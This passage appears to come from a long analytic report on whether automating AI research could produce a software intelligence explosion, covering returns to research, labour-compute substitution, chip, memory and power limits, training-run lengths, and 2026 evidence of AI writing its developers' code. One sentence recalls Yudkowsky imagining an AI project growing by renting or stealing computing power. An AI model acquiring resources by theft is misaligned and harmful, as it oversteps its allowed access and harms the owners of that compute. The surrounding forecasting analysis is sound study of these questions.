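Gundlach's finding matters most for an AI that has a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small model and ten times as efficient in a model trained with a thousand times more compute. As developers move from the small model to the large one, measured efficiency rises fivefold although nobody has invented anything. Past estimates of r may include such gains as research progress, but the gains would stop if compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues accept that this would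 make the true r lower than the historical estimate.

The bias is limited because frontier companies already train at very large scale, so they could still benefit from new designs whose advantages appear only at that scale. With fixed compute, they would lose the extra gain from each further increase in scale. Chan and colleagues also suggest that better methods of predicting large-scale results from small experiments could help AI researchers find such designs. Nobody has measured how much of the historical r would remain if compute were fixed.

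Better data may also account for some of the measured progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this bad news for the software loop if the improvements depend on people writing new material, but much less so if AI can filter existing data, set new problems and check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect the second approach to suit AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can quickly test whether a change works. Progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments.

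### More researchers or better ones

The equation describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which the number of researchers grows but their ability does not. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would hardly change the world. Some problems may need more capable researchers rather than a larger number of them.

This objection applies differently to two kinds of efficiency. If developers reduce the compute a finished model needs to run, the same chips can run proportionally more copies, as the equation assumes. If they make training more efficient, they can train a more capable model on the same chips, but the number of copies need not change. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, though they call this assumption questionable. The published estimates of r depend on it because they measure training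 efficiency.

Some evidence exists on how good the assumption is. Let AI labour grow as A^c, where c is 1 if Chan and colleagues are right. The loop then accelerates if c · r exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of how much extra computation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one, and of how quickly capability rises with training compute. Multiplying their figures gives

c = (0.15 to 0.3) × 6.5 ≈ 1 to 2.

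On these numbers, the assumption is about right or somewhat too cautious. But the lower-level estimates come from separate studies of different tasks and older models, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that they are out of date. The estimates also describe performance on tests, and a model that matches a stronger one on test questions when given more time may still lack the judgement to choose a promising line of research.

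Running AI has also become cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware and competition explain part of the fall. Even so, the number of AI researchers that a developer can run may be growing faster than gains in training efficiency alone would suggest.

Measuring progress by intelligence could also lower r. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so each doubling of research effort would have produced less of it. A lower r would not weaken the loop if small gains in intelligence made researchers much more productive. Both effects depend on how much a slightly better mind helps research, and economists have very little data on that.

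### Returns that fall along the way

The equation also treats λ and β as fixed, but r must eventually fall below 1 because no algorithm can improve without limit. This may happen early if AI helps with only part of the work, because the rest then becomes a bottleneck.

If AI could improve only some parts of its software, progress would speed up and then stall unless it learned to improve the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in the code that runs a model on its chips. Some of that code is already near its limit. Code that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, can at most double in speed. New network designs have more room for improvement, but testing them is expensive. Early acceleration is therefore weak evidence that r will stay above 1.

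*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out how far the loop would go. Davidson and Houlden ran a model of the loop many times, varying three uncertain quantities: how much progress speeds up as soon as AI takes over the research (2-fold to 32-fold), r (0.4 to 3.6), and how much software could still improve before it reached its effective limits (a factor of 10^6 to 10^16).

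Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with both algorithms and growing compute contributing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a yearly threefold gain from algorithms and a four- to fivefold increase in training compute. At those rates, algorithms alone would have to improve roughly 2,500-fold to match three years of progress and 200-billion-fold to match ten.

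Suppose automation immediately speeds up progress eightfold, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range on a logarithmic scale. If r is 0.75, algorithms improve about 160-fold in the first year, which equals about two years of recent progress from algorithms and compute combined. The limits hardly matter in this case, because progress slows long before it reaches them. If r is 1.5, modeled progress becomes infinite in about seven months, so the size of the explosion depends almost entirely on where the limits are.

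The limits are also the least certain of the three inputs. To estimate them, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains could be. Critics in the paper's online discussion argued that it should have stressed how rough its estimates were. One author replied that the uncertainty about the limits was much greater than the model allowed for, and accepted that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also include limits below a millionfold, which could end the acceleration before it had gone far.

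## Whether the supply of chips limits the process

If an AI workforce doubles while its stock of chips stays fixed, it has twice as many ideas to test but no more compute to test them with. Researchers usually test a change to a language model by training one model with the change and one without it, then comparing the two. If such experiments limit the speed of progress, most of the added researchers would be waiting for results. An AI can also reinvest its gains in more compute, through the hardware loop. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's early gains need no new chip factories holds only if better software and existing chips can take it far enough by themselves.

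### Labour and compute in research

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and taxi drivers, and the scarcer input limits output. Let L be research labour, K the compute for experiments and F the research effort they produce together. If the two inputs have equal shares and σ is 0.5, the standard formula becomes

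F = 2KL / (K + L).

If K stays at 1, research effort F is 1 with one unit of labour, 1.82 with ten, and 1.998 with a thousand. Even unlimited labour can at most double research effort. The table compares this case with two others.

| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 1.41-fold | 1.46-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
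| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 32-fold | 270-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Doubling the workforce has nearly the same effect in all three columns, so experience with small changes in staffing is a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase. The ceiling also depends heavily on the exact value of σ. With equal shares, it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 5 when σ is 0.7 and 512 when σ is 0.9.

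Whitfill and Wu worked out how the software loop depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r exceeds 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its share of research, which is why *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* cuts r to a third when compute has a weight of two-thirds. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then have set off an explosion on its own.

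These conditions are for acceleration that never ends. With a σ of 0.9, acceleration would eventually end, but research effort could still rise several hundredfold first, which could be enough to compress years of progress into months.

### Opposite estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They assumed that companies try to do research as cheaply as possible, so a company should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ from the size of this shift.

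The baseline version treats staff and raw compute as the two inputs and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses about 28% more compute per employee when wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop the software loop.

The alternative version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments needs more compute as the models grow. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

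The results differ because compute became much cheaper while the largest training runs became much bigger. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, and whether that is a sign that compute and labor are substitutes or complements depends on how the input is defined. The price of raw compute fell relative to wages, which points to substitutes, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, which points to complements.

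The data on research compute are weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption weakens the alternative version most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The data therefore cannot be used to tell whether companies traded experiments for staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version's estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

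Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI. It found that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce released models, and 90% went to experiments. They add that other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of language models. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since a company may count a run as training even if it never releases the model. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

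The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. Calculating the price of compute another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar, but in their own theory a σ of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With equal shares, a σ of 0.89 would still let research effort rise about 300-fold before reaching the ceiling.

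Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive because the data are poor and because it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute, the assumption on which the two versions differ.

### Whether experiments must match the largest models

Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest runs would stop growing, so near-frontier experiments would not need more compute. But a developer could not run more of these experiments, however many AI researchers it had.

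Some evidence suggests that experiments have to get larger as models do. Gundlach and his co-authors found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have underrated it. OpenAI considered experiments valuable enough to use most of its research compute on them, but its spending doesn't show how large the individual experiments were.

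However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from a series of very small training runs by fitting a curve to the results and extending it. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a developer can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain of this kind does not change whether progress accelerates. For that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues say more data are needed to settle the question.

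Training compute might limit progress even if experiments did not. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) · T.

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvements to the algorithms then add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Gundlach's results can be read this way, but Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading, in which developers looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other methods, but nobody knows how many it would find, because compute has grown throughout the history of modern AI.

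Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, responds to Epoch AI's bottleneck argument. Epoch argued that if experiments and insight are complements, acceleration can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where complements are common. One study it cited put σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. With equal shares, that value would limit the gain from unlimited research labour to about fivefold.

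Davidson doubts that such estimates carry over to AI research. Economists fit them to fairly modest changes in ordinary businesses, while the software loop might multiply research labour a thousandfold or more. The formula can give absurd answers over such a range. For example, if a team's only computer is a 1990s desktop, and labour and compute start with equal shares, then with σ at 0.7 a modern data centre would make the team at most five times as productive. Better researchers can also get more from each experiment by choosing it carefully or stopping it early if it is clearly failing. These are good reasons to doubt a ceiling of five, but they don't show that the true ceiling is high.

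### How much existing chips could add

A developer that wants more from hardware has several options, and they take very different amounts of time. The delays below are rough.

| Route | Typical delay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing chips better | Days to months | Room for improvement in the code, and other uses of the chips |
| Rent or buy more chips | Weeks to a year or more | Money, and what other owners will give up |
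| Design better chips | Several years | Testing and manufacture |
| Build chip factories and power plants | Several years | Equipment, construction and permits |

The quickest route is to use existing chips more efficiently, which can start at once but may bring only small gains. AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. A developer can also move chips from other work into research, but the available estimates suggest this would add little. If 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute already went to experiments in 2024, cancelling every final training run would have increased the compute for experiments by only 11%. Epoch AI also found that experiments took up most of OpenAI's total compute that year, so OpenAI could not have doubled its experiments even if it had shut down its products as well. The possible gain would be larger today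 if products now use a greater share of compute.

AIs that do research need some of this compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. As it grows, AI labour and experiments increasingly compete for the same chips.

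Renting or buying chips could bring a bigger gain, but a leading developer already has a substantial share of the world's AI chips. If its share were a tenth, taking over all the rest would increase its compute only tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so ordinary growth would bring the same increase in less than two years. A deal that doubled the developer's chips would be more realistic, and would put it about seven months ahead of ordinary growth.

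Research would speed up by less than the increase in chips, because some effort would be duplicated. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, doubling both labour and experiments makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and increasing both tenfold makes it about four times as fast. These one-time gains would be useful, but they would not amount to an explosion unless better software kept adding to them.

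In 2013, Yudkowsky imagined AI projects at places like a university or hedge fund. A project with a ten-thousandth of the world's computing power could have grown enormously by renting or stealing more. The companies closest to automating AI research today have much less room to grow this way. His claim that early gains need no new factories is still plausible for gains from better algorithms, but existing chips would add perhaps one doubling of these companies' computing power, or a little over three in the extreme case.

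### Software, chip technology and chip production

The slower routes can form feedback loops of their own. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide the hardware loop into two parts. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the equipment that goes into them. Together with the software loop, these give three kinds of intelligence explosion:

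- A software intelligence explosion uses better software alone.
- An AI-technology explosion adds better chip technology.
- A full-stack explosion adds more chip production as well.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect explosions that also involve better chip technology, or both better technology and more chip production (a "full-stack" explosion), to start more gradually than one driven by software alone. But they think both kinds could become very fast, and could happen even if the software loop stalled. The distribution of power would also differ, because a software explosion could take place inside one company, whereas a full-stack explosion would need factories, mines and power plants in many countries. They estimate that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, though this doesn't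 indicate how quickly that growth could happen.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which progress in one field of research helps the others. In the model, growth can accelerate through the combined effect of several feedback loops even if ideas keep getting harder to find in every field. As a simplified example, suppose that making software 1% better raises the pace of software improvement by 0.6% and the pace of chip improvement by 0.5%, and that making chips 1% better raises the pace of chip improvement by 0.6% and the pace of software improvement by 0.5%.

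Neither field can accelerate alone, because a 1% gain raises its own pace by only 0.6%, so its percentage growth rate falls. If both fields improve by 1%, each one's pace rises by

0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%.

The pace now rises by more than the technology itself, so the growth rate increases. In the general model, the same test applies to a table of the effects that each field has on the others. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures the combined strength of these effects, exceeds 1. In this example it is 1.1.

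Income adds another loop, since higher output pays for more research and computing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work without better algorithms, because more capable AI earns more money, which its owner can spend on training compute to make the next model more capable. They think this is already happening at the scale of a single company. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still finance most of their spending. The loop therefore depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken quickly if those expectations fell.

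Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other fields is, their equations reach infinity within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, about which there is wide disagreement.

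Construction delays are another reason for caution. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, investment in chips is proportional to income, so a company that earns twice as much adds chips twice as fast. Real suppliers can deliver twice as many chips only if they have spare factory capacity or time to build more factories. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

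### Chips, memory and electricity

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Human investors and engineers are responsible for most of this growth, so it is weak evidence of a hardware loop. The compute used in large training runs has grown faster, four- to fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the share of the world's AI chips that a large training run needs would double about every two years, so growth in training compute would eventually have to slow to the pace of chip production.

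A memory shortage can limit the production of AI chips even when factories can make enough processors. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A processor is useless without memory, so designing a better one would not relieve a shortage unless the new design needed less memory for the same work. New memory factories take years to build.

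Electricity is a similar constraint. A million AI chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included, need 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Suppose that computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year. Electricity use would then grow

3.3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.4-fold a year,

or about 70-fold in five years. Even if AI used only 1% of the world's electricity at the start, it would need 70% of today's supply by the end. Growth at the recent pace therefore requires either much more efficient chips or an enormous expansion of power generation.

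Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Developers may build some of this capacity elsewhere, so the total loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Money may become the tightest limit. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are already spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues say developers may "run out of GDP" because AI spending cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. AI could lift this limit by making the economy grow much faster, but it would have to do so before investors became unwilling to pay for the next round of chips.

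## How long each round of improvement takes

Even a developer with enough chips and good ideas must turn each idea into a working system before that system can help find the next improvement. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that an AI could do this quickly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that the length of each round, which he calls the generation time, is pivotal to how an explosion would unfold. Most growth equations leave it out and describe capability as rising smoothly, as if every gain sped up research the moment someone found it.

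A smooth equation works well if rounds are short, but a round of AI development can last months or years. Ord's example of short rounds is the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps, but the steps are so brief that people often don't hear them.

### Why rounds must keep shrinking

Let T_n be the time that the nth round takes and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability goes to infinity at a definite date if, and only if,

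Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n is infinite.

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds have a finite total and the gains do not. If the lengths have no finite total, only a limited number of rounds can finish before any given date, and their gains, each finite, add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are.

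Larger gains in each round make an AI's capability grow faster, but capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds also get shorter, with their length shrinking towards zero.

Suppose each round takes a year and increases capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it is still finite after any number of years. If capability, A, instead grows continuously under the same rule, dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one year, when capability growing in yearly rounds has only reached 2.

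The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that lowering the exponent in the smooth equation only delays infinity, as long as the exponent stays above 1. With an exponent of 1.01, infinity takes a hundred times as long to arrive as with an exponent of 2. In Ord's version, even enormous gains cannot bring capability to infinity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Capability never reaches infinity if the nth round takes 1/n years, but small and shrinking gains are enough if it takes 1/n^1.01 years.

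### Solomonoff's chip designers with a minimum round

Solomonoff's chip designers, in the simplified version that Ord uses, meet both conditions of the theorem. Their rounds take

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

and speed doubles in each.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), had no separate rounds. It assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the number of computer scientists stays constant. A fixed annual budget then buys AI scientists, and costs fall faster as the combined community of humans and AIs grows. If the budget could buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists in the first year at initial prices, the community becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually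 mean that the equations have stopped applying, but he still thought a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years very likely.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. Ord notes that Moravec later found smaller gains to be enough for infinitely many rounds of improvement to finish in a finite time. Suppose the first round takes two years. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the next three rounds take 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the next three rounds take 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and the total time grows without limit.

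None of these models sets a minimum time for a round. The table adds a three-month minimum to each round in the chip designers' example and compares the result with steady progress.

| Gain in speed | No minimum | Three-month minimum | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 3.75 years | 3.75 years | 8 years |
| 1,000-fold | Just under 4 years | 5.25 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | Just under 4 years | 7.75 years | 40 years |

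After 3.75 years, speed grows at a steady sixteenfold a year. The minimum time per round keeps speed from reaching infinity, but it delays a thousandfold gain by only 15 months. It therefore matters a great deal for the stricter definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires capability to reach infinity, and much less for the looser one.

Growth can also stay faster than exponential when rounds have a fixed length, if each round multiplies capability by more than the last. Suppose three-month rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Capability then rises about 1,000-fold in the first year and 67-million-fold in the second. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time, the length of each round, remains three months, which is why Ord wants researchers to measure the two separately.

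But he finds it quite plausible that each round would produce roughly the same percentage gain. In that case, growth would accelerate as long as AI kept shortening the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability approached its limit.

### Training runs

The feedback loops in AI development vary widely in length. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months to improve pretraining, and seconds to improve scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and manage its work. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider them the most significant of the slow processes that could limit a software-driven explosion, but found no direct evidence of how much these runs would hold back progress.

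The calculation that progress would reach ten times its initial pace after about 17 months assumes that every gain enlarges the research workforce at once. Training time could delay those gains. By the ninth doubling of algorithmic efficiency in that calculation, each doubling would take only about two weeks. A three-month training run would then span six doublings at that pace, and the resulting model would lack most of what AI researchers had discovered since the run began.

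Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that a run lasting more than 14 to 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI has since lowered this limit to about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027.

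A simple version of this argument suggests how the limit would change in an explosion. If better algorithms and chips make each hour of training more valuable at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. Using Epoch AI's figures of threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, this gives

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years,

or about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to shorten their runs as progress accelerated. But a month of training on the same chips supplies only an eighth as much compute as 8.6 months, so each model would depend more heavily on better algorithms.

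Training takes up only part of each round. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimated that one to two years passed between frontier models and that a training run took about three months. If a round takes a year and AI makes everything except training instantaneous, each round would still take three months, so rounds would become only four times as frequent. Companies have since released models more often, but a new release does not always require a full training run.

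Developers also have to test each model before they rely on it, even in their own research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before such internal use, which would add time to every round.

### Ways to shorten a round

Developers can keep improving one model through post-training, which starts from a trained network, so they don't have to repeat the longest stage. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that concluded AI can improve significantly without expensive retraining. That finding is evidence that a single model has room to improve, but not that it could keep improving through dozens of rounds.

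Improving tools is even quicker, because a developer can change a scaffold without altering the model. Ord expects these gains to run out soon if nothing else improves. He thinks a fixed model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some progress but is very unlikely to take off. He offers no measurements to support this judgement.

Training takes months and is the slowest step in each round of improvement. Eth and Davidson (2025) see more efficient training as a possible way to shorten it. There is strong evidence that algorithms have made training more efficient, but developers have mostly used the savings to build more capable models, and their training runs have grown longer. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train either an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time.

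Forethought estimates that retraining AI models makes acceleration take only about 20% longer. Without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double six times, because developers use one doubling to halve the length of a training run. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most, because if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, two are now needed.

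A second calculation in the same note assumes that full automation arrives while training runs still last 100 days, and that developers divide their compute equally between research and retraining. The explosion then takes 16 months instead of five. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long as it would without retraining. The first calculation gives a much shorter delay because it assumes that developers have already shortened their runs by the time progress becomes fast. The more suddenly automation arrives, the less time they have to do this, and the longer the delay.

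Both calculations are rough. The first assumes that researchers stop work during training, though they can keep looking for improvements. The second can still reach infinity because it updates the AI continuously. By Ord's theorem, it could not if training happened in separate runs of some minimum length. Neither calculation includes gains from post-training or from making finished models cheaper to run, and these gains could make a round much shorter.

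### Fast minds and slow experiments

When discoveries depend on earlier ones, faster minds can help even if more minds cannot. Yudkowsky described the economic resource of time as the ability of events to happen one after another. Human neurons fire about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in a second can involve at most about 100 sequential steps. An ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds would contain only about 10^12 remarks after 150,000 years.

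The first advanced AI might not think this fast, especially if it already needed most of the available chips. Yudkowsky could not rule this out, though he noted that better algorithms would bring larger gains in that case.

The more difficult objection is that experiments limit the speed of each round. Faster thinking would speed up mathematics more than particle physics, where researchers have to wait for accelerators. Yudkowsky proposed judging which limit applies by whether a field's equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the slow part, whereas physicists schedule every minute of an accelerator's time. By this test, AI research looks more like particle physics, because developers try to keep their chips busy day and night.

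Once thinking became fast, investors would have more reason to build faster instruments. But Yudkowsky conceded that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and that the wait might slow an explosion the way delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor. Sandberg (2018) found that computation is still far from its physical speed limit. He also found that communication and sensing have already reached theirs, although they could carry more data, so faster processors cannot remove every delay.

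Yudkowsky replied that a fast AI would resemble a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. It would learn as much as possible from each observation and use its limited access to the world to get faster tools. He thought its total waiting time might not seem long from outside.

That may be true for problems where scientists have already collected plenty of data. But many experiments in AI research are training runs, and a given run on given chips takes the same time no matter how fast the researcher thinks.

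### Infinite on one scale, finite on another

Changing the scale used to measure intelligence can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but growth that approaches infinity by a certain date usually still does so on the new scale. This is true of a logarithmic scale, so Ord thinks researchers looking for this kind of growth don't need to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

Some measures can become infinite after only a small improvement in the system being measured. A system that fails on one task in ten averages ten attempts per failure, and one that fails on one task in a thousand averages a thousand. If the success rate then rises from 99.9% to 100%, the number of attempts per failure becomes infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but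 it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

Ord concludes that growth towards infinity is much harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. He thinks merely faster-than-exponential growth is much more likely, but gives no probability for either. He doesn't find the result reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast, even without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

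Ord's argument also limits what we can learn from early measurements. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity at a definite date. The outcome depends on how growth behaves over the whole range of capability, including levels that no one has reached. Near the threshold, a small difference in how quickly the rounds get shorter can change the outcome, and Ord warns that existing measures of intelligence are too rough to detect it.

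## What AI development had shown by late 2026

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the companies that build it, and outside investigators had found that one of these companies was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These are separate measures, because AI can do a large share of research tasks without speeding up progress much if the tasks left to people are the slow ones. Faster progress also may not sustain itself if it still depends on growing budgets and more chips.

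### How much of the work AI does

Most figures on automation come from the companies themselves. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures count code, and researchers who produce more code don't necessarily make proportionally more discoveries.

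Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. It estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index would be wrong to the extent that Claude misjudges its own contribution. Even if the ratings are right, the effect on progress could be small. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

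OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, based on its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

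Outside judges have been harder to satisfy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended in much the same way. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. But these judges knew the problems well and had no stake in the agents' success.

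AI does best on tasks where a score immediately shows whether a change has worked. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Models have also become better at judging what to try next. When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, the Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

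### Whether progress has sped up

Public test results show little acceleration. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Released models may give a misleading picture of AI progress, because companies use their newest models internally first. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that public models alone could suggest one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models now rule out this reading.

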